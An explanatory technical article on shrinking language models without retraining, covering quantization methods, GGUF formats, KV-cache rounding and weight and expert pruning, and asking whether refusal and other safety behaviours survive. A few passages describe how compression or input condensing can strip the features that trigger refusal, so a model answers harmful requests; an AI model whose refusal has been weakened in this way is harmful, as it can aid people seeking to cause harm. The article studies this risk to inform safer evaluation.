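# Training-free compression of neural networks and whether safety behaviours survive it

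## What training-free compression is and which safety behaviours are at stake

Training-free compression makes a trained neural network smaller without further training, by storing its numbers less precisely or deleting some of them. People mostly use it on large language models, the networks behind chat assistants, because these models need a lot of memory and the hardware that can hold them is expensive. Developers have usually also taught these models to behave in particular ways, such as declining to help a user poison someone. People who design compression methods mainly try to keep the model good at its tasks, but researchers can separately test whether the taught behaviour survives.

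### Weights, tokens and bits

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software running it picks one, appends it and repeats the process. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) describes the usual design. Each token starts as a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Every layer adds to those numbers in two steps. The attention step draws on the earlier tokens, and the feed-forward step processes each token's list on its own. A final step converts the result into probabilities.

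Weights are the numbers that determine what each layer adds. They are set during training and then stay fixed, while the activations, the lists of numbers that pass through the layers, differ for every input. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits (two bytes), and a model in that form is the full-precision model. Google's Gemma 3 27B has about 27 billion weights, so at two bytes each they take up about 54 GB, which matches the Google figure quoted in *Gemma 3 QAT Models* (Willison, 2025).

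Quantization means storing the numbers with fewer bits. Four bits can distinguish only sixteen values, so every weight has to move to one of sixteen levels on a grid, and a group of weights shares the grid's step size. For Gemma 3 27B the arithmetic gives 13.5 GB at 4 bits, and Google reports 14.1 GB. The small excess is presumably the step sizes plus some parts that stay at higher precision. Many published files mix precisions on purpose, so their average comes out fractional. One example is the set of builds of Qwen3.5 397B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, that ubergarm, in *Qwen3.5 397B A17B GGUF*, lists: 194 GiB at 4.206 bits per weight, 138 GiB at 2.99. (A GiB is about 7% more than a GB, which matters when people quote one size in each unit.)

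Pruning, the other main way to shrink a model, deletes weights or larger parts, of which the most important are currently experts. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers replace the single feed-forward step with many parallel ones, the experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and runs only the best few. The layer's output is the sum of the chosen experts' outputs, each multiplied by its router score. In 75 of the 78 layers of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, the router chooses eight of 256 experts, and one further shared expert runs on every token. Hyeon and Do (2026) point out in *Is Retraining-Free Enough?* that all the experts must be held in memory even though only a fraction of them run on any given token. Deleting some of them (expert pruning) is therefore an attractive way to save memory.

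### How a model learns to refuse

Pretraining, the first phase of training, teaches a model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The resulting base model continues a harmful request much as it continues any other text. Models learn to refuse in a later phase called alignment.

The simplest version is supervised fine-tuning. Developers assemble prompts with model answers, including some harmful prompts answered with a polite refusal. They then make those answers more probable by adjusting the weights to minimise the negative log-probability of each answer token, given the prompt and the answer so far. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on 2023 work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that making refusals around 5% of the training examples is often enough to get safe responses to around 95% of harmful prompts.

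*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes the loss for this procedure as α times the loss on harmful prompts plus (1 − α) times the loss on benign ones, and notes that a larger α improves safety at some risk to usefulness. Developers can also use reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a reward, and a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

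In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) found that the training method and the architecture independently affect how a model computes refusal. They trained three models of 8 to 9 billion weights (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B) to refuse, using three methods: plain supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written-out reasoning about why a request is unsafe, and ORPO, which trains on preferences between answers. No method produced refusal that was at once spread beyond a few fragile components, harmless to the model's abilities, and correctable by small edits. So a finding about how one model's refusal fares under compression may not carry over to a model that learned refusal some other way.

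Refusal is also stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities. Companies may put separate filters around a model in their own products, but the model itself has no separate refusal module that could be excluded from rounding.

### Where the definition draws the line

Training-free compression means making a trained model smaller without retraining it afterwards. Retraining changes the weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly runs data through the model, computes a loss (a number for how far the output falls from some target), and adjusts each weight to lower that loss. Training-free methods can still run data through the model, as long as they don't use it to adjust the weights by gradient descent. People who compress models commonly do this with sample text, called calibration data, and use what happens inside the model as it processes the text to decide what to round finely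 or delete.

Researchers call the rounding version post-training quantization, which *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines as quantizing a pretrained model "without further training". In this term, "post-training" means after all training is over, but developers also use the word for the alignment phase, which is itself training.

Two common procedures clearly count as training-free: quantizing a model using statistics from sample text, and deleting experts without fine-tuning afterwards. Chhabra and Khalili quantized two Llama models with AWQ, a rounding method that takes activations into account. They first ran a sample from the Pile, a large public text collection, through each model to collect statistics, without using gradients to update any weights. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) scores each expert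 by how heavily the router weights it and how large its output is, then deletes the low scorers in one go, with no fine-tuning. Even a model that loses half its experts this way counts, because the definition concerns what happens after the deletion and sets no limit on how many experts are deleted.

*GLM-5.2-504B*, a model build by 0xSero on the file-sharing site Hugging Face, is not training-free because it adds a training step after pruning. 0xSero applied the REAP criterion to GLM-5.2 and kept 168 of the 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, then trained only the 75 routers until the pruned model's next-token probabilities came closer to the original's. The routers are just 0.016% of the parameters, but they contain about 80 million weights and determine which experts run for every token in 75 layers.

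Hyeon and Do, who proposed this kind of router repair, would disagree. They argue that "retraining-free" should mean leaving the experts alone while allowing a light recalibration of the router. They reason that the router learned its scores when all the experts were present and intact, so its choices no longer fit once some are removed or altered, and the errors compound from layer to layer. They conclude that strong performance is often impractical without any recalibration. That may well be right as advice for building a usable model.

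The stricter definition of training-free is more useful for finding out whether safety behaviours survive compression. Training a pruned model to imitate the full-precision one, which is a form of recovery fine-tuning, pushes it back towards the original's behaviour, possibly including its refusals. If the model then refuses properly, nobody can tell whether refusal survived the pruning or was restored by the training. The stricter definition also excludes the InstinctRazor build of Qwen3.5-122B, which went from 245 GB to 48 GiB, because its makers distilled the model after quantizing it, meaning that they trained it to match another model's outputs.

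Quantization-aware training also falls outside training-free compression, because the developer simulates low precision during training, before the final rounding. The model computes with rounded weights while the optimiser makes small corrections to a full-precision copy, so the weights gradually settle where rounding does less damage. The Gemma 3 sizes above come from models made this way, as do the checkpoints in Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models*. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used the method for Kimi K2 Thinking, rounding the expert layers to 4 bits during post-training, which is also when developers normally teach refusal. The resulting file is the same size as an ordinary 4-bit one, but its weights aren't a rounded copy of a model that was already finished. Chhabra and Khalili excluded such methods from their study because the methods often need fine-tuning, which can itself affect safety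 in unintended ways.

Methods that use gradient descent only on the rounding are hard to classify as training-free or not. *Optimize Weight Rounding via Signed Gradient Descent for the Quantization of LLMs* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced one called SignRound. Ordinary rounding sends a weight at 3.4 steps on the grid to 3. SignRound adds a learnable offset between −0.5 and +0.5 of a step to each weight before rounding, so the 3.4 can become 3 or 4. It learns these offsets, along with two numbers that set how far to clip the range, in 200 gradient steps and leaves the original weights unchanged.

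SignRound resembles training in that it has a loss, an optimiser, data, backpropagation and an adjustable number for every weight. But for most weights it can only choose between two neighbouring grid points, and its target is the original model's own output. The target can't settle whether SignRound counts as training, since router repair also aims at the original's output. Router repair differs in that it lets the gradient move weights freely. Researchers also classify these methods differently. The 2023 paper presented SignRound as combining the strengths of quantization-aware training and post-training quantization. Its sequel, *SignRoundV2* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), classifies it as post-training quantization, which the paper describes as avoiding both optimisation of the task loss and further fine-tuning of the model's parameters. It reserves "training-free" for simpler searches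 without gradient steps. *SEPTQ* (2026) classifies OmniQuant, which learns clipping thresholds and some transformations of the weights, as quantization-aware training.

SignRound-type methods, which tune the rounding, are best treated as borderline cases of training-free compression, and reports of any result that depends on one should name the method. The difference between tuned and plain rounding is easy to miss in practice. Intel's repository for its 4-bit build of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B holds one version with tuned rounding and another, in a separate revision, with plain rounding to the nearest value. Intel's page recommends the tuned version in general but adds that nobody has validated it for this model.

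### The behaviours at stake

"Safety" covers several things that a compressed model could lose separately.

- Refusal: the model declines requests for help with causing harm.
- Resistance to jailbreaks: it goes on declining when someone rewords the request, or interferes with how the model generates text, in order to get around the refusal.
- Avoiding over-refusal: it answers harmless requests, including ones that merely sound alarming.
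- Fairness: it doesn't fall back on stereotypes about groups of people when the facts in front of it leave a question open.
- Truthfulness: it doesn't repeat common misconceptions or assert things that are false.
- Absence of deliberately removed knowledge: where a developer has made a model forget something, such as dangerous technical detail or private data, the model can't produce it again.

There is a tradeoff between refusing harmful requests and avoiding over-refusal. A model that declined everything would handle harmful requests perfectly but be useless, and *Every Sample Counts* (2026) describes over-refusal as an unintended consequence of safety tuning. The sixth item differs from the others because compression would do damage there by bringing something back.

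Research groups also differ in where they draw the line between safety and ordinary quality. Cheng and colleagues (2023) included TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, among the eleven tasks they averaged to get SignRound's accuracy score. By contrast, *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) assesses safety, fairness and privacy separately from performance.

### Why anyone would expect a problem

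Compression methods try to limit damage to the model, which they nearly always measure as a distance between the original model's numbers and the compressed model's. SignRound minimises ‖WX − W̃X‖², where X is the input to a block of the network, W the original weights and W̃ the rounded ones. Lasby and colleagues use ‖h(x) − ĥ(x)‖², the squared difference between a layer's output before and after experts are removed, and design their deletion score to keep an upper bound on it small. Neither expression includes a term for refusal or any of the other behaviours on the list.

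That alone proves little, because the same expressions have no term for arithmetic or French, and compressed models can often still do both. If the distance were zero, every behaviour would survive, including refusal. But the distance is never zero, so some error remains, and two things influence where it occurs. One is the calibration data. Chhabra and Khalili's pruning experiments used two alternative sets, one built from harmful instructions that a model had declined and the other a general instruction set with safety-related prompts removed. A method calibrated on the general set has no direct examples of the model refusing.

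The other influence is what the designers check afterwards. SignRound's 2023 evaluation used eleven tasks, including common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension and school-level science, but none tested whether the model still declined harmful requests. If a design choice had badly damaged reading comprehension, the average scores would have dropped and the designers would presumably have changed it, but those scores would not have shown a weakening of refusal.

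*Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) observes that current instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback optimise a model's behaviour at full precision, without considering how later compression will affect it.

*Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) studies a related technique, which condenses a model's input and leaves the model unchanged. It argues that a compressor trained only to preserve meaning can preserve the content of a harmful request but lose whatever features of the text trigger refusal, so the model understands the request and answers it. This is at best an analogy for training-free compression, because the compressor is itself trained and the main model's weights stay intact. Rounding or deleting weights disturbs both the model's recognition of harmful requests and its ability to answer them, and the compression objective alone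 is not enough to predict which is damaged more.

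## How quantization shrinks a model without training

Quantization replaces each weight with a small whole number and stores a scale for converting those numbers back into approximate weights. Common methods differ mainly in how many weights share a scale and how they protect the most important weights.

### Scaling and rounding

Suppose the software has to store 0.31, −0.07, 0.92 and −0.44 in 4 bits each. The simplest recipe takes one scale from the largest number in the group. In the notation of *Memory-Efficient Speculative Decoding with Quantized Draft KV Cache* (2026), the scale is

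s = max|x| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

where b is the number of bits. At 4 bits the denominator is 7, so the scale is 0.92 / 7, or about 0.131. The software divides each number by the scale, rounds to the nearest whole number and stores the result, a code between −7 and 7. When the model runs, it multiplies the codes by the scale again.

Adding a fifth number, 9.2, to the same group changes the scale to 9.2 / 7, about 1.314, and puts the levels ten times further apart.

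| Original | Code, scale 0.131 | Restored | Code, scale 1.314 | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 2 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.07 | −1 | −0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 7 | 0.92 | 1 | 1.31 |
| −0.44 | −3 | −0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| 9.2 | not in the group | | 7 | 9.20 |

Quantization changes each number by at most about 0.06 when the outlier is left out, but including it turns three of the four small numbers into zero and increases the other by 43%.

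Affine quantization also stores the group's minimum and spaces all sixteen codes evenly from the minimum to the maximum. It restores the four numbers as 0.29, −0.08, 0.92 and −0.44, which is closer than before. But it is also inaccurate when the group includes the outlier 9.2. It then restores the same four numbers as 0.20, 0.20, 0.85 and −0.44, so 0.31 and −0.07 become the same number.

Smaller groups limit the rounding error an outlier causes, because the outlier sets the scale only for its own group. But they take more memory, since a 16-bit scale adds half a bit per weight if 32 weights share it and an eighth of a bit if 128 do. Using more bits per weight also reduces the error. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, gives the standard approximation that the average squared rounding error is Δ²/12, where Δ is the gap between neighbouring levels. Each extra bit roughly halves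 the gap and so cuts that error to about a quarter.

### LLM.int8(): outlier columns stay in 16 bits

Large language models produce outliers like the 9.2 in their activations. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found activations up to 20 times larger than their neighbours. A model with 6.7 billion weights produced about 150,000 outliers per sequence of text, all in just six of the positions in each token's list of numbers. Setting those six positions to zero raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts real text, by 600 to 1000%. Zeroing the same number of random positions raised it by about 0.1%.

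LLM.int8() rounds both the weights and the activations to 8 bits, so that the hardware can multiply them as whole numbers. The activations form a table with a row for each token and a column for each position in the list. Nearly every row has a huge value in the same few columns, so giving each row its own scale doesn't help, but those columns can be handled separately. LLM.int8() takes every column that contains a value larger than 6.0 in magnitude and multiplies it by its weights in 16 bits. It multiplies everything else, more than 99.9% of the values, in 8 bits and adds the two results.

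Dettmers and colleagues tested this on a 13-billion-weight model, using web text. Full precision gave a perplexity of 12.45. Rounding with one scale per matrix gave 19.08, worse than a model half the size rounded the same way. Using separate scales for rows and columns gave 16.48. LLM.int8() matched full precision at 12.45.

The method finds the outliers while the model is running, so it needs no calibration data, and a user can download a model, convert it and run it straight away. It rounds each number to the nearest level without minimising any measure of error, and relies on the threshold to exclude the worst cases from rounding. However, using 8 bits only halves the memory, and rounding to the nearest level does much more harm at 4 or 3 bits.

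### GPTQ: later weights absorb earlier errors

Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, stopped rounding each weight in isolation. They looked for the set of rounded weights that best reproduces a layer's output as a whole:

argmin over Ŵ of ‖WX − ŴX‖²

SignRound uses gradient steps to minimise this distance, where Ŵ denotes the rounded weights. GPTQ minimises it with linear algebra, using inputs X from a small set of sample texts.

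For example, suppose an output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₁ and x₂ nearly always rise and fall together. Rounding w₁ from 0.31 to 0.26 lowers the output by 0.05x₁. Adding 0.05 to w₂ before rounding it too makes up almost all of the difference. If x₁ and x₂ were unrelated, changing w₂ couldn't compensate for the error in w₁, and GPTQ would leave w₂ unchanged.

For a full layer, the information about which inputs go together sits in a matrix H = 2XXᵀ, which holds the second derivatives of the squared error (hence "second-order information"). After rounding the weight w_q, GPTQ adds the following correction to the weights it hasn't rounded yet:

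δ = −(w_q − quant(w_q)) / [H⁻¹]_qq · (H⁻¹)_:,q

The fraction is the scaled rounding error, and the last factor is the column of H⁻¹ that distributes it among the remaining weights. GPTQ then rounds the next weight, which already includes its share of the correction, and continues until all the weights are rounded. The last weights to be rounded have few others left to compensate for their errors.

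An older method by some of the same researchers also used this correction, but it chose the rounding order separately for each row of the weight matrix and took about an hour on a network of 25 million weights. Frantar and colleagues found that the order hardly matters in large layers. All rows can therefore be rounded in the same order and share one H, which cuts the computation by a factor of thousands. GPTQ quantized models of about 175 billion weights to 3 or 4 bits in roughly four hours on a single graphics processor.

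GPTQ counts as training-free compression even though it changes weights before rounding them, because it computes each correction by solving a formula once, with no gradient descent on a loss.

GPTQ's dependence on the sample text is more of a concern. H records only how inputs behave on that text, so GPTQ preserves accuracy for the combinations of inputs that occur there and may lose it for others. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) argued in *AWQ* that GPTQ can overfit the sample and distort what the model has learned about other kinds of text.

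### AWQ: scaling up the weights that matter

Lin and colleagues started from an experiment with OPT-6.7B, a 2022 model from Meta. Rounding its weights to 3 bits, with one scale per 128 weights, raised perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. They then kept 1% of the weight channels in 16 bits, where a channel is the set of weights that multiply one particular activation. Perplexity fell to 11.39 when they chose the channels with the largest activations, but only to 22.37 when they chose those with the largest weights. With randomly chosen channels, it was 24.23. Activation size was therefore a much better guide than weight size to which weights needed protecting.

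Mixing 16-bit and 3-bit weights in one matrix is awkward for the hardware, so AWQ instead protects the important channels by multiplying their weights by a factor s before rounding and dividing the matching activations by s. Without rounding, the two operations would cancel exactly. In the first example, the levels are 0.131 apart. If s is 2, the weight 0.31 becomes 0.62, which rounds to 0.657, and halving that gives 0.329. The error is now about 0.02 instead of 0.05, and the scale hasn't changed because 0.92 is still the largest number in the group.

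Enlarging the important weights helps only up to a point. In OPT-6.7B, doubling the important 1% of weights brought perplexity to 11.92, but multiplying them by four gave 12.36. At four times their size, they were more often the largest weights in their group, which widened the gaps between the values available to the other weights in the group.

AWQ therefore searches for a compromise in each layer, by minimising

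L(s) = ‖Q(W · diag(s)) (diag(s)⁻¹ X) − WX‖

where Q means rounding. That is again the difference between the layer's output before and after. It doesn't search over every possible factor. It sets s to the average size of each channel's activations raised to a power α, and tries values of α between 0 (no scaling) and 1. With this search AWQ reached 11.39 on OPT-6.7B, the same as keeping 1% in 16 bits.

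Lin and colleagues use a small calibration set of ordinary pretraining text to avoid tuning the model to one task. They argue that AWQ is less likely than GPTQ to overfit, since its scaling factors depend on the sample text only through one average per channel. But if a channel were active only when the model processes a harmful request, its average on general text would be low, and AWQ would give it little protection.

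### GGUF files and what Q4_K_M means

People who run models on their own computers mostly encounter quantization through llama.cpp, an open-source program, and its file format, GGUF. The older GGUF types divide the weights into blocks of 32. Q4_0 stores one scale per block, and Q4_1 also stores a minimum, as in affine quantization.

The newer k-quants save space by quantizing the scales too. *Explanation of the new k-quant methods* describes the 4-bit type, Q4_K, which groups 256 weights into a super-block of eight 32-weight blocks and stores each block's scale and minimum in 6 bits each. The 4-bit weights take 1,024 bits, the block scales and minimums take 96, and the two 16-bit numbers that convert those 6-bit values back take 32. The total is 1,152 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight.

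A Q4_K_M file uses more than 4 bits per weight on average. The "4" is the nominal number of bits, the "K" stands for k-quant, and the "M" (medium) refers to a mixture that stores some parts of the model in more precise types. According to Qwen's documentation, a suitable mixture reduces the error a lot for a slight increase in size. The documentation for llama.cpp's *quantize* tool lists Q4_K_M at 4.8944 bits per weight for Llama-3.1-8B. Kurt lists it at about 4.5 bits, which is the figure for the basic block, but his files were 69.41% smaller than the 16-bit original, which works out to 4.89 bits per weight.

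Other labels are even less accurate. On the same model, Q3_K_M uses almost exactly 4 bits per weight and Q2_K uses 3.16, so a "3-bit" GGUF file and a 3-bit AWQ model are compressed by quite different amounts.

K-quants need no calibration data, because the software picks each block's scale and minimum only to keep the squared rounding error of the weights small. Users can add an importance matrix, for which llama.cpp runs sample text through the model and sums the squared activations that each group of weights multiplies. Rounding then gives more weight to errors in weights that multiply larger activations, much as in AWQ. The matrix helps most at low bit widths. In *qwen3 4b lowram bench*, a user's 2026 test of Qwen3-4B, Q4_K_M raised perplexity by 0.30 without the matrix and 0.25 with it, while Q3_K_M raised it by 2.23 without and 1.39 with.

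A GGUF label describes how a model's weights are stored, not whether the model was compressed without training. *Kimi K2.6 GGUF* describes a build averaging 4.549 bits per weight that imitates Moonshot AI's official 4-bit release, which was made with quantization-aware training. *GSQ* (2026) describes a method that further optimises the rounding in finished GGUF files of Qwen3-8B and saves the result in the same format.

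### How much ability survives at each bit-width

Kurt made thirteen GGUF versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from one 16-bit file, changing only the label he passed to llama.cpp's converter. He tested them on school maths problems (GSM8K), common-sense reasoning, instruction following, general knowledge and truthfulness. This table combines some of his results with llama.cpp's size figures.

| Type | Bits per weight | Size (GiB) | Average of five tests | GSM8K | Perplexity |
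|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F16 | 16.00 | 14.96 | 69.47 | 77.63 | 7.32 |
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 7.95 | 69.41 | 77.48 | 7.33 |
| Q6_K | 6.56 | 6.14 | 69.23 | 78.17 | 7.35 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.70 | 5.33 | 69.36 | 78.54 | 7.40 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 4.58 | 69.15 | 77.41 | 7.56 |
| Q3_K_L | 4.30 | 4.02 | 68.78 | 74.07 | 7.81 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.00 | 3.74 | 68.07 | 73.16 | 7.96 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.64 | 3.41 | 65.49 | 68.31 | 8.96 |

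The average barely changes down to about 4.9 bits. Small gains over full precision, like the GSM8K scores at 5 and 6 bits, are probably noise, and Kurt warns against reading much into them. Below about 4.9 bits, the losses grow quickly and unevenly. Q3_K_S lost more than nine points on GSM8K, where the model has to get several steps right in a row, but less than one point on the common-sense test. Perplexity doesn't capture all of the variation, since three 5-bit types had the same perplexity, 7.43, but GSM8K scores ranging from 75.66 to 79.08.

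A larger and newer model shows the same pattern. PrismML, an American company that makes very low-bit models, tested builds of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B on fifteen benchmarks in *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*. The full-precision model averaged 85.07, and a build at 5.2 bits per weight averaged 84.99. A build labelled "2-bit", which used 2.8 bits per weight, averaged 72.73. Its score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 93.42 to 88.93, but its score on competition maths fell from 93.33 to 57.5. These uneven losses agree with Kurt's, but PrismML was advertising a rival to these builds and chose which ones to test, so an independent check would be welcome.

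As with SignRound's evaluation, none of these benchmarks tests refusal.

### Rounding the KV cache

Software can also round what a model computes while it runs. In the attention step, the model turns each token into two lists of numbers, a key and a value. It compares each new token with the keys of all the earlier ones and mixes their values according to how well the keys match. The software stores the old keys and values in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. The cache grows with every token, and *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) notes that it can take up more memory than anything else in long conversations or when a server handles many users at once.

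Quantizing the cache leaves the weights unchanged. *Kitty* (2025) points out that this is harder than quantizing the weights, because the cached values don't exist until the model processes the text and so can't be quantized once in advance.

The arithmetic is the same scale-and-round, so accuracy again depends on which numbers share a scale. Per-tensor scaling uses one scale for the whole matrix, so a single outlier makes the rounding coarser for every entry. Per-token scaling gives each token's key its own scale, but this isn't much better because key outliers sit in the same few channels (positions in the key vector) for every token, making the rounding coarser for nearly all of them. Per-channel scaling gives each channel one scale across all tokens, so the large numbers share scales with each other and don't make the rounding coarser for the small ones.

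An 8-bit version of per-channel scaling, in *GPU-Accelerated INT8 Quantization for KV Cache Compression in Large Language Models* (2026), sets the scale of channel d to

s_d = max over t of |K[t, d]| / 127

where K[t, d] is the key of token t in channel d. It needs only one extra number per channel, however long the text is.

Per-channel scaling is hard to apply as tokens arrive, because the largest number in a channel may belong to a later token. KIVI, as *OScaR* (2026) describes it, therefore collects new tokens in a full-precision buffer and rounds their keys in blocks once enough have built up. Values vary less than keys from channel to channel, so KIVI gives each token's value its own scale. *Memory-Efficient Speculative Decoding* adopted the same layout for a small helper model, with 32 tokens per block of keys and the latest 128 keys in 16 bits.

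Another family of methods spreads each outlier across all the channels before rounding. *RateQuant* (2026) gives one such method, QuaRot, as X̂ = Q(XR)Rᵀ, where R is a random rotation that does the spreading. Multiplying by Rᵀ after rounding undoes the rotation, so only the rounding error remains.

Most of these schemes take their scales directly from the cache and need no calibration data. RotateKV is an exception because it uses sample text to decide how to reorder the channels. The simple schemes round to the nearest level and rely on the grouping to keep the model's output error small, without minimising any measure of that error.

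Cache quantization is a setting in the software that runs the model, so two people can download identical weights and get different answers because one of them rounds the cache. The cache holds the keys and values of the user's request and of any safety instructions placed before it. A refusal result for a quantized model is therefore incomplete unless it is reported with both the weight format and the cache precision.

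### One-bit and ternary models

The most extreme quantization limits each weight to two or three values. PrismML's Ternary Bonsai 27B stores every weight of its language model as −1, 0 or +1, with one 16-bit scale for each group of 128 weights. A three-valued weight carries log₂3, or about 1.585 bits, and the shared scale adds 0.125, for a total of 1.71 bits per weight. Current software stores each weight in a 2-bit slot, so the file is about 7.2 GB instead of 5.9 GB. The 1-bit version uses 1.125 bits per weight.

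Rounding an ordinary model this coarsely does a lot of damage. With a scale of 0.68, the four numbers from the first example would become 0, 0, 0.68 and −0.68. Yet PrismML reports an average of 80.49 on the fifteen benchmarks for its ternary model and 76.11 for its 1-bit model. Both score higher than the much larger 2.8-bit build of Qwen3.6-27B.

PrismML probably did more than round Qwen's weights. In its announcement of July 14, 2026, PrismML (2026) states that the Bonsai 27B models "have been trained using Google v5 TPUs", Google's chips for machine learning. Its *Technical references* page also says the 27B whitepaper covers the "training approach". The model card describes the models as derived from Qwen3.6-27B with the architecture unchanged, which is consistent with either rounding alone or training. The announcement doesn't explain whether the company retrained Qwen's weights at low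 precision or used some other procedure, but by the company's own account the models were trained, so they fall outside training-free compression.

PrismML has since replaced this generation with Bonsai 2, a family of four ternary models. According to the company's documentation, the 27B version takes 5.95 GB and keeps 98.2% of the full-precision model's benchmark average, up from 94.6% for the first ternary 27B. The Bonsai 2 overview doesn't explain how the weights became ternary, so the case for excluding it is based on its predecessor. Using Bonsai 2 as evidence about rounding would be safer if PrismML first confirmed that no training took place.

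## How pruning and expert removal shrink a model without training

Good methods for choosing individual weights to prune have existed since 2023, but removing those weights saves less memory than one would expect. Deleting whole experts from a mixture-of-experts model saves memory directly but damages the model more, and how much depends heavily on the sample text used to choose which experts to delete.

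### Choosing single weights to delete

The oldest rule, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights closest to zero and needs no sample text. *Wanda++* (2025) describes it as assuming that the inputs to a layer have similar sizes. Outliers like those LLM.int8() keeps in 16 bits break that assumption, so a small weight that multiplies an outlier can contribute more to the output than a large weight elsewhere.

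Suppose an output is 0.5x₁ + 0.2x₂, and over some sample text x₁ has a norm of 1 and x₂ a norm of 4, where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared values over all tokens. Magnitude pruning deletes the 0.2 because it is the smaller weight. That removes a term of size 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, while deleting the 0.5 would have removed a term of size only 0.5.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore scored each weight by the product. Their method, Wanda, gives the weight that connects input j to output i the score

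S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂

and deletes the lowest scorers, so in the example it deletes the 0.5. The weights that remain don't change. Wanda also compares weights only with others that feed the same output, so every output loses the same share of its weights. On LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, this gave a perplexity of 7.26 after deleting half the weights, against 7.95 when Wanda compared weights across the whole layer.

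*SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones, using GPTQ's correction with the rounded value set to zero. If two inputs were always equal, it could delete one weight and add its value to the other without changing the output. Usually some error remains. For a deleted weight w_m, the error after the best possible correction is w_m² / [H⁻¹]_mm, where H is the same matrix as in GPTQ. SparseGPT uses this error to choose which weights to delete.

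Pruning removes a different set of weights for each output, so an exact solution would need a separate matrix inversion for each one. SparseGPT avoids this by working through the matrix one column at a time and correcting only the weights in later columns. All the outputs can then share one sequence of inverses, and pruning a model of 175 billion weights takes about four hours on a single graphics processor. Like GPTQ, SparseGPT counts as training-free compression.

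Sun and colleagues compared the three methods after deleting half the weights in models from the LLaMA family, averaging accuracy over seven tasks.

| Method | LLaMA-7B perplexity | LLaMA-7B accuracy | LLaMA-65B perplexity | LLaMA-65B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-precision model | 5.68 | 59.99 | 3.56 | 66.97 |
| Magnitude pruning | 17.29 | 46.94 | 5.90 | 62.74 |
| SparseGPT | 7.22 | 54.94 | 4.57 | 66.30 |
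| Wanda | 7.26 | 54.21 | 4.57 | 66.67 |

Magnitude pruning did even worse on OPT-175B, another Meta model. Frantar and Alistarh found that it could delete only about 10% of the weights before accuracy suffered. At 50%, it raised perplexity from 8.35 to about 43,000, while perplexity with SparseGPT was 8.21. They also found that larger models in the same family lost less at a given sparsity, and guessed that larger models have more weights to spare.

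Surprisingly, Wanda matches SparseGPT without correcting the remaining weights. Sun and colleagues showed that SparseGPT's score becomes the square of Wanda's if one ignores how inputs vary together and keeps only their sizes. They also found that adding weight corrections to Wanda made no difference at 50% sparsity. At 70%, the corrections cut LLaMA-7B's perplexity from 84.50 to 29.65, but the model was still badly broken. So at the sparsities people would want to use, choosing which weights to remove seems to matter much more than correcting the rest.

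Later methods add gradient information to the score. *Wanda++* computes gradients over one region of the model at a time, then lightly optimises that region after pruning. If that optimisation adjusts the weights by gradient descent, the method is at best a borderline case of training-free compression, like SignRound.

### Why scattered zeros save little memory

Deleting a weight in these methods means setting it to zero, and a zero stored in 16 bits takes as much space as any other 16-bit number. Saving memory requires a format that stores only the non-zero weights, plus some record of where they belong. The simplest record is a bitmask, which spends one bit per position to mark whether a weight is there. With a sparsity of s and b bits for each surviving weight, the average cost is

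(1 − s) · b + 1 bits per original weight.

Storing a pruned model with a bitmask takes one extra bit per original weight to record which weights remain. At 16 bits per weight and 50% sparsity, storage averages 9 bits per original weight, so deleting half the weights saves 44% of the memory. At 4 bits per weight, the average is 3 bits, a saving of 25%. Deleting only a quarter of the weights in a 4-bit model saves no memory, because the bitmask takes up all the space freed.

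To compare pruning fairly with quantization, Frantar and Alistarh deleted half the weights in OPT-175B and rounded the rest to 4 bits in the same pass, which takes the same memory as rounding every weight to 3 bits with GPTQ. The sparse version had a slightly better perplexity, 8.29 against 8.68, but only people whose software can read the sparse format benefit from it.

Zeroing weights often doesn't make a model much faster either, because graphics processors are built to multiply full tables of numbers and usually multiply the zeros too. Some NVIDIA processors can skip zeros that follow a regular pattern called 2:4, in which at least two of every four consecutive weights are zero. Sun and colleagues measured a total speedup of 1.24 times with this pattern on LLaMA-7B. However, the pattern forces a group of four important weights to lose two of them, while a group of four useless ones may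 keep two. When Wanda was used to prune LLaMA-7B, the model's perplexity rose from 7.26 with freely placed zeros to 11.53 with the 2:4 pattern.

A user could also pick a smaller model instead of pruning a larger one. LLaMA-65B scored 66.67 on the seven tasks when half its weights were deleted from any position, compared with 65.38 for the unpruned LLaMA-30B. It scored only 62.84 with the 2:4 pattern, which deletes two of every four consecutive weights. Pruning in the pattern that hardware could exploit in 2023 was therefore worse than using a model half the size.

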